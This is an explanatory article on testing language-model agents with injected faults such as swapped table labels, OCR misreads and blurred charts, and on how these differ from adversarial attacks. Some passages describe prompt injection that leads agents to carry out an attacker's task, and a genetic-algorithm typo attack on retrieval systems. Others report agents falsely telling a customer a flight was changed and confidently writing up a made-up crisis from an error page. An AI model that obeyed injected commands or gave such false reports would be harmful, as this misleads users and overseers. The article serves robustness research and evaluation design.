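# Testing language-model agents with deliberately corrupted tables, OCR errors and blurred images

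## What these tests do and why they are run

In a perturbation test, researchers put one known error into the material an AI agent works from and compare the result with a run of the same task without the error. The error might be two swapped column labels in a table, a misread digit in a scanned letter or a blurred chart. An agent is a language model (a program that is trained on large amounts of text and answers in text) that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a spreadsheet reader or a web search and acting on what they return.

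An agent rarely gets a file the way a person sees it, because other software usually converts the file first. The agent largely assumes that the conversion is accurate, and the tests mostly examine what happens when it isn't.

### From a file to an answer

In an invented example, a company's quarterly report contains a revenue table, a scanned memo and a bar chart. In the table, the North division's revenue rises from 40 million in the first quarter to 44 million in the second, and South's rises from 25 million to 30 million. According to the memo, the fastest-growing division gets a bonus if it grew by more than 15%. The chart shows each division's customer complaints, with a line above which a division loses its bonus. Someone asks an agent which division gets the bonus. South grew by 20% and North by 10%, and South's complaints are below the line, so the right answer is South.

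The agent receives the table through a parser, a program that matches numbers to their headers and returns a structured copy. Merged cells and stray footnotes can cause parsing errors. If the parser swaps the two quarter labels, every number still comes from the report, but both divisions seem to have shrunk, and the agent reports that nobody earned a bonus.

The memo is a picture of text, so optical character recognition (OCR) must first convert it into machine-readable characters. If the OCR program reads 15% as 75%, the bonus disappears again. If it reads "l5%", with a letter in place of the 1, the agent at least has a sign of the error.

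The chart may go straight to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Shrinking the image or putting a watermark across the bars could make South's bar look taller than it is. This error is harder to find than one in the parsed table or the OCR text, which anyone can open and check. The misreading happens inside the model, and the only record of it may be what the model writes afterwards.

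Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) built a language-model agent system for *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of 614 paired runs. Ordinary Python libraries open the spreadsheets and extract text from the PDFs, and a vision-language model processes the images. They call information "upstream" when an earlier step produced it. The parsed table, the OCR text and the chart image are upstream inputs to the agent's next step, and an error in any of them is a fault, whether it arose by accident or a researcher introduced it.

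The notation is short. Let x be an upstream input as it should be. An operator, π, is the rule or program that makes one kind of error, and

x′ = π(x)

is the damaged version. In the bonus case x is the parsed revenue table, π swaps the two quarter labels, and x′ is the table with the labels swapped. A perturbation is one controlled change of this kind. The clean run uses x and the perturbed run uses x′, with the model, question, tools and instructions all held the same.

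The injection point is where x′ replaces x. Mazhar and colleagues mostly damage the parsed copy rather than the original file, reasoning that extraction and parsing errors are more common than corrupted source files. Damaging the parsed copy also lets researchers know exactly what the agent received, whereas an error added to the original file might not survive parsing.

### Four reasons to inject errors

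Standard benchmarks leave out input errors. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual tests of tool-using agents have well-formed questions, clearly distinguished tools and tools that always work. This matters because clean scores seem to be a poor guide to performance on damaged inputs. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on two benchmarks, first clean and then with information missing, added or falsified. Every model scored lower on both, losing an average of 21.8% of its clean score on one benchmark and 26.4% on the other. Two of the models, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max, had the same clean score of 64.0 on one benchmark, but the first lost 15.5% of it and the second lost 43.1%.

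Some errors have little effect, though. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, mostly on fairly small models, typos and rewordings cut accuracy by less than 5%, while misleading details about the tools cut it by roughly 40%. Both studies altered inputs such as requests, instructions and tool descriptions. Their results make it likely that agents also do worse on flawed tables and scans than their scores on clean inputs suggest, but they don't show how much worse.

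Another reason to introduce errors deliberately is that natural ones are rare, mixed together and often unlabelled. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997), a survey of ways to test computer systems, argues that errors in working hardware and software are infrequent, and that field conditions vary so much that the statistics are doubtful. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) shows similar problems in a personal-assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. It documents 22 incidents over eight weeks, some of which went unnoticed for hours and one for 60 days. Nearly every incident involved a trigger, a design flaw that spread the damage and a gap that hid it, so even a full investigation does not give a clean estimate of any one error's effect.

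Errors are probably not rare in scanned documents. The text extracted from NASA's scan of the 1997 survey by Hsueh and colleagues is full of them. The title appears as "Faultinjection TechniquesandTools", and "percent" appears at one point as "percen¢". NASA's catalogue lists the survey as NASA-CR-204801, but the extracted text has NASA-CR-2068OI. The last two characters are the letters O and I in place of the digits 0 and 1, a typical OCR confusion. The 6 in place of the 4 could be another misreading, or the cover could carry a different number, and the extracted text alone isn't enough to tell which.

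For OCR, the stronger objection to using natural errors is that they come without labels. Someone has to go back to the page to find the right value, whereas a researcher who injects a fault has both the original x and the corrupted x′ from the start. But injection doesn't give failure rates, as Hsueh and colleagues concede, so a firm that wants to know how often its agent will misread an invoice still has to count real misreadings.

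Changing one thing at a time also allows a causal claim. If the two runs differ only in x′, a difference in the answer comes from the fault or from chance. A language model can respond differently to the same input twice, so many pairs or repeated clean runs are needed to support the claim.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reports and corrects a mistake that shows why different faults should be compared on the same tasks. The paper tests a program that attaches a warning to suspicious tool results. An exploratory study suggested that the warnings did harm when the fault was an order whose payment no longer matched its items. But different faults had been placed on different tasks, so the tasks could have been responsible. A later experiment put both kinds of fault on each of the same 50 tasks and found that the warnings had no measurable effect, good or bad, for the payment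 fault.

Even a sound pair supports a claim about only one operator, at one severity (its strength on a stated scale), with one agent set-up. That claim also depends on the edit changing only one thing. Xu and colleagues use a second language model to check that each edit changes a single target, keeps the task's goal and leaves at least one way to succeed.

Another reason for these tests is the worry that a plausible wrong value can go unnoticed. A crash stops the work or produces an error message, but a wrong number in the right format can cause a silent failure, which is a wrong answer with no error message and no visible change in how the agent worked. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where the agent expected news. The model wrote a confident industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models),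 and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. People reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while the automated tests had mostly kept passing. Wu selected the incidents because they were silent, so they cannot show what share of all failures are silent.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tasks with simulated tools and made a chosen tool return either an explicit error or a well-formed but wrong result. They counted an agent as recovering if it responded sensibly, by retrying, taking another route or giving up on an impossible task, whether or not its final answer was right. With temporary faults, agents recovered about 81% of the time from explicit errors and about 28% from wrong results. With permanent faults, the figures were about 38% and 18%, a smaller gap partly because recovery from explicit errors was already poor.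 The gap averaged 37 percentage points across both kinds of fault, even though the prompt included a warning that tools might fail.

This is the best supported of the four arguments, because a matched experiment and a production record lead to the same conclusion.

Damaged inputs can also cause obvious failures. *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, a 2026 study of agents that copy values from component datasheets, reports that many of its runs with planted faults aborted with a visible error.

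### From fault injection to agents

The method is much older than language models. Hsueh and colleagues surveyed work in which engineers attached probes to chip pins, exposed processors to heavy-ion radiation and used software to flip bits in memory, then checked whether the machine's error detection caught the damage. The set-up had a library of faults, an injector, a workload for the machine to run and a monitor. The close equivalents in an agent test are operators, a program that applies them, a set of tasks and a trace, which is the ordered log of the agent's steps. The hardware tests also produced silent errors. In experiments with the injection tool Xception, up to 73% of the faults injected into certain processor units led to wrong results that nothing detected.

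Chaos engineering applied the idea to large internet services. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how Netflix ran a program called Chaos Monkey, which shut down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours so that engineers would build services that could survive the loss. Programmers tend to test the "happy path", where no input causes an error, and chaos engineering was meant to correct that. A typical experiment breaks one service for a small group of users, leaves a control group alone, and compares how many video streams each group starts per second. The term "perturbations" also carried over, and chaos engineers use it for the faults they inject, according to *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020).

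*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applied the approach to agents by making tool calls time out, hit rate limits or return incomplete data. On models that are now old, a simple agent recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met. A more elaborate agent, which also wrote a critique of its own work after failures, recovered from 35 of 52.

In those recoveries, agents do something new, which is to reinterpret a fault, retry or look elsewhere. A processor with a flipped bit keeps using the wrong bit unless some mechanism catches it, and a Netflix service follows a fallback that an engineer wrote in advance. Mazhar and colleagues describe a case where a parser misreads merged headers and the calculated growth comes out larger than the company's total revenue. The agents try other readings of the table, parse it again with different settings and cross-check the results, which increases the job from three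 steps to nine. The same flexibility can also lead to errors, as it did with Wu's imaginary platform crisis.

It also complicates the measurement, because the agent's next steps determine what evidence it sees. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent whose flight change fails although the tool reports success. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only afterwards looks up the booking, which is unchanged. In another, it looks up the booking first and still makes the same false statement. The fault and the wrong answer are the same in both runs, so comparing final answers would not show that the agent had retrieved the contrary evidence before answering only in the second run.

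### Do invented faults resemble real ones?

The main objection to these tests is that their designers invent the errors. An agent might struggle with errors it would never encounter at work, or handle the invented ones but fail on real ones.

There is some evidence for the second possibility, at least for software that looks for faults. Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector learns rules from clean runs, such as that prices are positive. It flagged 79.6% of the silent faults in a set of difficult benchmark tasks. The researchers then had someone who had not seen the detector's rules write new faults from Wu's classification of real incidents. The detector caught 46% of those that fell outside the kinds of rule it had learned. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), the datasheet study, reports a detector that caught all 25 silent failures planted on one model. The paper states that this result holds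 by construction, because the faults withheld exactly the tools whose use the detector checked.

Realism has to be shown for each operator separately. A parser could plausibly swap the labels of two adjacent quarters, but moving a column of names under "revenue" may not be a plausible error, though both count as column swaps. Zhou and colleagues tie each of their 22 kinds of perturbation to a bug report they checked by hand or to a published study. That is a reasonable minimum, but a bug report establishes only that a fault has happened, not how often it happens, how severe it usually is or which other errors come with it. The most direct way to find out is to compare the artificial errors with naturally damaged inputs. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for street photographs and found a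 strong correlation between average performance on synthetic and real corruptions. That is encouraging for artificial image damage, but it is not evidence about a swapped column or a misread 15%.

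## How realistic faults differ from adversarial attacks

An OCR program that misreads 15% as 75% and a forger who types 75% into the memo give the agent the same text, but researchers study the two cases separately. A realistic fault is an error of a kind that occurs unintentionally, while an adversarial attack is a change that someone chooses in order to make the system fail. The difference is mostly in how the change came about, which affects what a test score means.

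### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote the difference down as two formulas. They were working on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "toucan". For realistic damage, the quantity is an average:

E{c ∼ C} P{(x, y) ∼ D} ( f(c(x)) = y )

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and D is the distribution the test images come from. The classifier is f, and c is a corruption such as blur, so f(c(x)) = y means the classifier still gives the correct label after the blur. P is the probability of that, which is the accuracy on images with corruption c. C is the collection of corruptions, each weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the real world, and E averages the accuracy over them.

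For attacks, the quantity is a minimum:

min{‖δ‖ₚ < b} P{(x, y) ∼ D} ( f(x + δ) = y )

Here, δ is a change to the image's pixel values, and ‖δ‖ₚ is its size. The value of p determines how size is measured. Size is the ordinary straight-line distance when p = 2 and the largest change to any single value when p = ∞. The budget b keeps the change small, and min takes the lowest accuracy that any change within the budget can produce.

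Read literally, the second formula picks one δ and applies it to every image, because the minimum stands outside the probability. Real attackers can usually make a new change for each image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a definition that allows for this. In slightly adapted notation it is

P{x ∼ D} ( d(x, Err) > ε )

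where Err is the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong, d(x, Err) is the distance from x to the nearest of them, and ε is the bound. An image counts as safe only if there is no error within ε of it.

The same ideas apply to agents if f stands for the whole agent set-up and an operator π replaces c. Agent tests usually have a short list of faults instead of a continuous range of changes, so running every task under every fault is enough to find the minimum.

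In an invented example, an agent has ten tasks, each with a table, a scanned page and a chart, and gets all ten right on clean inputs. Each of five faults makes the agent fail two tasks, and each task fails under only one fault.

| Fault | Tasks that fail | Accuracy under this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped column labels | 1 and 2 | 80% |
| Deleted table row | 3 and 4 | 80% |
| Misread digit in the scan | 5 and 6 | 80% |
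| Missing line in the scan | 7 and 8 | 80% |
| Blurred chart | 9 and 10 | 80% |

The agent succeeds in 40 of the 50 runs, so its average accuracy is 80%. Its accuracy under the worst single fault is also 80%, because each of the five faults causes the same number of failures. But an attacker who can pick the fault for each task will swap the labels in tasks 1 and 2, delete the row in tasks 3 and 4, and so on, reducing the agent's accuracy to 0%.

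A different agent could also average 80% if it failed tasks 1 and 2 under all five faults and never failed the other eight. Its accuracy under the worst single fault would still be 80%, and an attacker who picks the worst fault for each task couldn't push it any lower. A table of accuracy by fault would be the same for both agents. Telling them apart takes the full grid of tasks against faults, which is a good reason to publish it. A "worst-case" score, such as worst-case retention for degraded images, could refer to either accuracy under the worst single fault or accuracy when the attacker picks the worst fault for each task.

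When an attacker has only a few faults to choose from, the average failure rate limits how many tasks the attacker can break. If all faults have equal weight, the share of tasks that fail under at least one of them can't be more than the number of faults times the average failure rate. For five faults and an average of 20%, that limit is 100%, and the first agent reaches it. If the average were 1%, the attacker could break at most 5% of the tasks. With a hundred faults to choose from, though, the attacker could break every task even at a 1% average.

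Random failures can also lower the per-task minimum. An agent that fails 5% of its runs at random will pass all five versions of a task only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), even if the faults have no effect. A fair comparison would also give the agent five clean runs of each task and count the task as failed if any of those runs fails.

### Five differences

The most obvious difference between realistic faults and adversarial attacks is intent. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reviews attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model. It distinguishes adversarial examples from random noise by their explicit malicious intent. This distinction is hard to apply to a test, because a motive can't be inferred from a wrong digit, and a researcher who blurs a chart is also looking for failures.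 Intent matters more over time, because an attacker adapts when a firm adds a check, whereas an OCR program keeps making the same mistakes. A defence that works against today's attacks may therefore not last.

A second difference is how the change is chosen. An adversary picks it for its effect, whereas a researcher running a fault test fixes a rule in advance that determines, often with some randomness, where the damage goes. Hendrycks and Dietterich call such rule-based changes "classifier-agnostic", meaning that they don't depend on the model under test.

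Choosing faults for their effect usually requires feedback from the model, and checking for that feedback is probably the most useful of the five tests. In the ten-task example, an attacker with no feedback would have to choose a fault at random and would break 20% of the tasks, the same as the average. To get accuracy down to 0%, an attacker would have to try all five faults on each task or be able to predict the results. For image classifiers, Ford and colleagues search for errors with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error.

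A researcher's choices can also introduce feedback. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, compares the models under one generic attack, chosen because it had worked well in preliminary experiments. A researcher who drops every fault operator that had no effect in a pilot does much the same, and the average over the remaining operators will overstate the harm that such faults do.

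The limits on the change also differ. An attack on an image classifier has a size budget, meant to keep the change too small for a person to notice. A fault has to be realistic instead, and a realistic fault can be as large as a missing page. For *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024), a study of how OCR errors affect document question answering, several annotators refined the artificial damage to documents until they couldn't distinguish it from real samples.

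A small change isn't necessarily an attack, however. Ford and colleagues tested a classifier on images with heavy random noise, first directly and then after saving the noisy images as compressed JPEG files. The compression wasn't designed to fool a classifier, and people can hardly see the difference it makes, but accuracy fell from 57% to 10%.

Finally, a good score supports a different claim in each case. A good average across realistic faults supports an estimate of accuracy under the corruptions tested, in the proportions tested. Those proportions are often set by convention. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula weights corruptions by their real-world frequency, but their benchmark, ImageNet-C, weights its 15 types equally. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that the quality of such an estimate depends heavily on which corruptions the benchmark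 includes. Some corruptions overlap, meaning that models that do well on one also do well on the other. Three of the 15 types in ImageNet-C are kinds of noise, so a model that handles noise well may get credit for it three times.

A model's accuracy under an attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might find more failures. Calculating a neural network's exact worst case means solving an NP-hard problem, which is generally intractable for large cases, for every test image. Ford and colleagues note that hundreds of papers had proposed defences since 2014, but that they knew of only one with robustness figures confirmed by a third party.

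### Cases near the boundary

Ordinary typos become an attack when someone uses an algorithm to choose them. *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (Cho, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduces GARAG, which chooses typos with a genetic algorithm. It makes many copies of a document with different typos and scores each copy on whether the search tool still retrieves it and whether the language model becomes less likely to give the right answer. It then combines and alters the most effective copies, and repeats the process. The attack had a high success rate on standard question-answering tasks.

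Each typo in a document altered by GARAG could be an accident, but the combination was selected because it broke the system. There are more than 10²³ ways to place ten typos in a thousand characters, so finding one that breaks the system does not show that a careless typist would ever produce it. Typos did little harm when Zhou and colleagues tested them without a search, but the systems and inputs were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A cleaner comparison would be to run GARAG's own typo generator with the search switched off.

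A fault aimed at a cell that the question needs is harder to classify. The researcher chooses it by looking at the question but not at the model, as with the question-aware table faults in the RADAR benchmark. Without feedback from the model, this is still a fault test, but its result applies only when a needed cell is wrong. Suppose a table has 200 cells, the question depends on four of them, and the agent answers wrongly in 40% of the runs in which one of those four is wrong. A single error in a random cell would hit one of the four only 2% of the time, so it would cause a wrong answer this way in about 0.8% of runs. The 40% rate measures how the agent handles an error that matters, but it would be badly misleading as a forecast of how often the agent will fail.

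Xu and colleagues' method is close to this case. A language model reads each task and its benchmark data and writes an edit to suit it, without using the tested agents' results. However, the model that selects the edits, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is also one of the ten models tested. It might find its own edits unusually easy or hard to handle, though this isn't feedback in the usual sense. Its results don't show a clear bias either way, since it lost only 4.4% of its clean score on one benchmark but 24.7% on the other.

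A plausible false figure in a document could be either a fault or an attack. A report might quote last year's revenue because an editor forgot to update it, or because someone wanted the agent to approve a loan. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, counts planted documents of this kind as "misleading evidence" and treats them as poisoning of the collection. For a test, it is more helpful to classify the figure by how the researcher chose it. It is a fault if the researcher took it from a list of common mistakes or inserted it with a fixed operator of the sort used for document errors, and an attack if the researcher tried several wordings and kept the one the agent believed. Both tests show how the agent responds to that document, but only the test with a fault gives any basis for estimating how the agent would do on documents with honest mistakes.

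In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places commands in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. This works because language models take in instructions and data as the same stream of text and have no formal way to tell them apart. A successful injection makes the agent carry out the attacker's task, rather than just do its own task badly, as it might with a wrong revenue figure. *AgentDojo* combines 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and chat applications with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases.

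Debenedetti and colleagues' attacks are mostly generic and not tuned to any model, so they would count as faults under the feedback test alone. They are still attacks, because no parser or OCR program will accidentally produce a working order to transfer money to a stranger. Some accidental cases are borderline. For example, an agent might take an instruction on a scanned form to post it back by Friday as an order. But that instruction is correct data, which the agent has misused.

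*AgentDojo* sometimes models an attacker like the one in the ten-task example, who uses the best attack for each case. It does this by counting a case as lost if any attack in a set succeeds. Chance failures are less of a problem here than in the fault version, since an agent is unlikely to email a security code to an attacker by accident. The 2024 results are out of date for current models, but researchers still use the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on it.

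### Are the two kinds of robustness linked?

Ford and colleagues argue that errors in random noise and adversarial examples are two signs of the same weakness. Their argument starts with one clean image that the classifier gets right. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n pixel values, and the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat near the image, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

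d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The formula follows because only one direction matters, the one that leads straight to the boundary. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the error rate gives the distance to the boundary.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, have 3,072 values each, so a typical noisy copy is much farther away, at 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54. Random noise spreads over all 3,072 directions and mostly doesn't cross the error boundary. An attacker can put the whole change into the direction of the nearest error, and so needs a change less than a twentieth of the size.

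Real neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but for most of the test images, the nearest error the researchers found was about as far away as the formula predicts. The fit was loose for some images. For a picture of a panda, they found an error at a distance of 0.024, while the prediction for a different wrong label was 0.246. They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the model. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of noisy images wrong, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. So if a classifier makes any errors in noise, there must be errors fairly close to most noisy images.

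The training results gave some support too. Training on noisy images and adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images, each improved average results across the corruption benchmark. Several published defences that had failed against attacks didn't help with noise either, so a noise test is an easy check on a new defence.

Robustness to adversarial attacks is only partly linked to robustness to realistic faults. Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 classifier much worse on some corruptions. Under severe contrast changes, its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary classifier. A model for handwritten digits became more robust to small adversarial attacks but no more robust to noise.

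The argument also depends on geometry that a spreadsheet doesn't have. A pixel can change by a thousandth of its range, but two column labels are either swapped or not. The argument might carry over to the images given to a vision-language model, although Ford and colleagues tested only classifiers. For tables and text, the counting argument from the ten-task example seems a better guide. The average failure rate limits the damage an attacker can do when there are few corruptions to choose from, but this limit becomes very weak as the number of options grows.

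There is indirect evidence that language-model agents that handle realistic faults well may not resist adversarial attacks well. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when the injection worked. Xu and colleagues found a weak tendency for more capable models to handle faults better. The three most capable of their ten models lost less than half as much performance on average as the others, but the trend was not statistically significant, and two DeepSeek models with almost equal capability lost 4.4% and 46.6% on the same benchmark.

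These studies used different models and tasks two years apart, so the contrast is only suggestive. Even within *AgentDojo*, whether the more capable models were more robust depends on the measure, because they were more likely to do what the attacker wanted but also more likely to finish the user's task under attack. Someone who needs robustness to both realistic faults and adversarial attacks should test for both.

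### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. It applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, particularly those due to interaction with people or other systems. A damaged table that a parser passes to an agent would seem to fit that description. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among the threats. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but the general wording appears to cover it.

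Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones. Paragraph 4 then covers what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, while adversarial robustness falls under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. On this reading, intent determines which legal duty applies, although it is a poor guide to designing a test. The false revenue figure comes under paragraph 4 if an editor forgot to update it and paragraph 5 if someone forged it.

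Nolte and colleagues call the split artificial. The EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act includes accidental causes in its definition of cybersecurity, and a certificate under that act can count as proof that a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so it is unclear which definition applies. The Commission's 2020 white paper put resistance to attacks under robustness, the 2021 draft moved it to cybersecurity, and one of the final AI Act's introductory recitals still places it under robustness.

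The requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 15 sets no pass mark for either kind of test and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

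## Setting up matched clean and perturbed runs

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends writing down the claim in observable terms before causing any failure. For the bonus question, the claim might be that the agent still names South when the parser swaps the two quarter labels, because it can go back to the report and check. To test that, a researcher has to decide where to make the swap, which answers to accept, what to keep the same in both runs and how many runs to do.

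### Where to put the fault

| Injection point | Example | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | Swap the labels in the report itself | The parser and the agent together | Recovery by checking the source, which is now wrong too |
| Rendered page | Blur the scanned memo before OCR | The OCR program and the agent together | Errors in particular characters, which the researcher can't choose |
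| Parsed copy | Change 15% to 75% in the OCR text | The agent's response to an exactly known error | Whether the parser or OCR program would make that error |
| Tool result | Change a revenue figure that a database lookup returns | The agent's response to one bad result | Anything the agent does without calling the tool |

An error inserted in the original file imitates a typing mistake by the report's author well, but a parsing error poorly. When a parser swaps two labels, the report itself is still correct, so an agent can discover the swap by opening it. If the researcher makes the swap in the report instead, every later copy contains the same mistake, and the agent may have nothing to check it against.

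Damaging the rendered page image before OCR can produce more natural errors than editing the text, because a smudge often affects several neighbouring characters at once. But one OCR program might read 15% of a blurred page correctly while another reads 75%, so the researcher needs to save the OCR output. If a vision-language model reads the page directly, there is no text to edit, so the image is the obvious place for the fault.

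Corrupting the parsed copy gives the researcher the most control, but an agent that can reopen the intact file can avoid the fault. Whether to allow this depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the agent will have access to the files in actual use, reopening one is a real recovery, and blocking it would make the agent look worse than it is. If the claim is about how well the model reasons from a bad table, the researcher has to remove the intact file, because otherwise the score also reflects the agent's ability to recover by reopening it.

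Testers must also choose whether the damage persists when the agent parses the file again. Damaging only the first copy imitates a passing glitch, while damaging every copy imitates a parser with a consistent bug. Consistent bugs may be more common. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used a language model to classify 57,240 discussion threads about public tools for agents. Of the failures they could use, 91% recurred on every call until someone fixed them. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to report faults they can reproduce.

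Iannillo et al. alter tool results with a program placed between the agent and its tools, so neither needs to be changed. He et al. alter some returned values but leave the stored records intact, so other information can still reveal the error. An agent might also avoid the fault by chance if it chooses a different tool. Zhu et al. prevent this by attaching the fault to a group of interchangeable tools, so that it affects whichever one the agent calls first. The agent can then recover by switching to another.

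In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) corrupts the request instead. When the agent asks for the weather in London, the test software changes the city to Manchester, and the agent gets a proper report for Manchester. The values in that report are consistent with each other, whereas a single altered temperature might conflict with the rest and reveal the fault.

### Which answer is right after the fault

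Suppose the OCR program misreads the memo's 15% threshold as 75%, but the agent can open the scan. The right answer is still South, and the agent has a way to find it.

If the OCR program drops the threshold percentage and the agent has no scan, nobody can tell whether South's 20% growth was enough. The agent should say that the threshold is missing or ask for it, because answering "South" would be a guess even if it were correct.

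The hardest case to score is when the agent has only the text with 75% in it. Neither division grew that much, so the evidence now supports answering that nobody gets the bonus. A very careful agent might question such a high threshold, but one that answers "nobody" hasn't reasoned badly. An agent that answers "South" has ignored the memo.

When a digit has been misread, the correct answer can depend on whether the agent can open the scan, so evaluators have to choose the injection point and the answer key together. A practical check is to have a person attempt the damaged task with only the files and tools the agent will have.

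Mixing these cases can give the worse agent a higher score. In this invented test, two agents each do 100 perturbed runs, and the table shows how many times each responded correctly.

| Right response | Runs | Careful agent | Guessing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original answer, which the agent can still find | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| Saying that the answer is unclear, or asking | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| The different answer that the input now supports | 20 | 18 | 18 |
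| Total | 100 | 85 | 53 |

Suppose the guessing agent gives the original answer by luck in 10 of the 30 unclear runs. If the researcher marks every run against the original answer, the careful agent scores 40% and the guessing agent 45%.

Iannillo and colleagues saw something similar. In one run, the agent told the user that its map search wasn't working and offered to try another approach. The language model that graded the answers gave it 0 out of 10 on every measure. In another run, the agent did unit conversions from memory without calling any tool, and it scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools.

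Xu and colleagues handle missing information better. In one of their tasks, they remove a figure needed to value a company acquisition. The correct value is still $5,871.6 million, but the agent has to ask for the missing figure, which a simulated user then supplies. The task would be unanswerable without that reply, so it tests whether the agent asks.

A study's definition of recovery can also hide errors in the clean run. Mazhar and colleagues count a perturbed run as recovered if its outcome matches the clean run's. That is reasonable for studying how a fault changes an agent's behaviour, but it would also count a run as recovered when both runs give the same wrong answer.

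Even with a correct answer key, poor marking can hide the effect of a fault. Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs, with and without a wrong value in the first tool call. The fault raised the measured error rate by 22.0 percentage points when a program checked the tool calls and the values in the answers, but by 2.5 points when a panel of three language models marked the same runs. With a simple text-matching rule, the measured error rate fell by 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city still shared words with the reference text. The reference texts contributed to the problem because they described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") without giving the answer.

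The clean tasks need checking too. In 360 of the 945 tasks that Gurram could verify, the stored list of correct tool calls contradicted the user's question.

### What to keep the same

The clean and perturbed runs should use the same prompts, tools, model version, time limits and marking. Small differences in set-up can change the results more than the fault does. Gurram's original prompt named the tools but didn't list the parameters they accept. Adding the parameters raised GPT-4o-mini's clean accuracy from 28.2% to 54.5%, a bigger change than the average effect of the fault.

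Retry rules are easy to overlook. If the software around the agent automatically repeats failed calls, the model may never see a temporary fault. Xu and colleagues allow three attempts after a timeout or rate limit in both clean and perturbed runs.

A company can change a hosted model or the computers it runs on from week to week. Alternating clean and perturbed runs spreads the effect of any such change over both groups. If all the clean runs came first, that effect could be mistaken for the effect of the perturbation.

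A random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, can keep the fault the same by making an operator pick the same cell of the same table each time. The model's own choices are harder to fix, because most model providers either offer no seed or don't guarantee the same output after changing their systems, as *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports. In Iannillo and colleagues' system, the faults also depend on which tools the agent has called, so two agents can get different faults from the same seed. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by writing the false reply in advance and giving it to every model.

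The clean input should also pass through the software that injects the faults, using an operator that changes nothing. Opening and re-saving a spreadsheet can turn dates into numbers, and re-saving an image as a JPEG changes its pixels. If only the perturbed input goes through the software, the comparison measures the combined effect of the fault and the re-saving. Iannillo and colleagues ran every task without their program, with the program running but changing nothing, and with the program injecting faults. The idle program made no statistically significant difference, although they couldn't rule out a slight effect for one combination of model and agent software.

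For each perturbed run, the log should record the operator, the target (such as a cell or a line of text), the severity and the seed. The damaged input is also worth saving, since a later version of the operator may not reproduce it.

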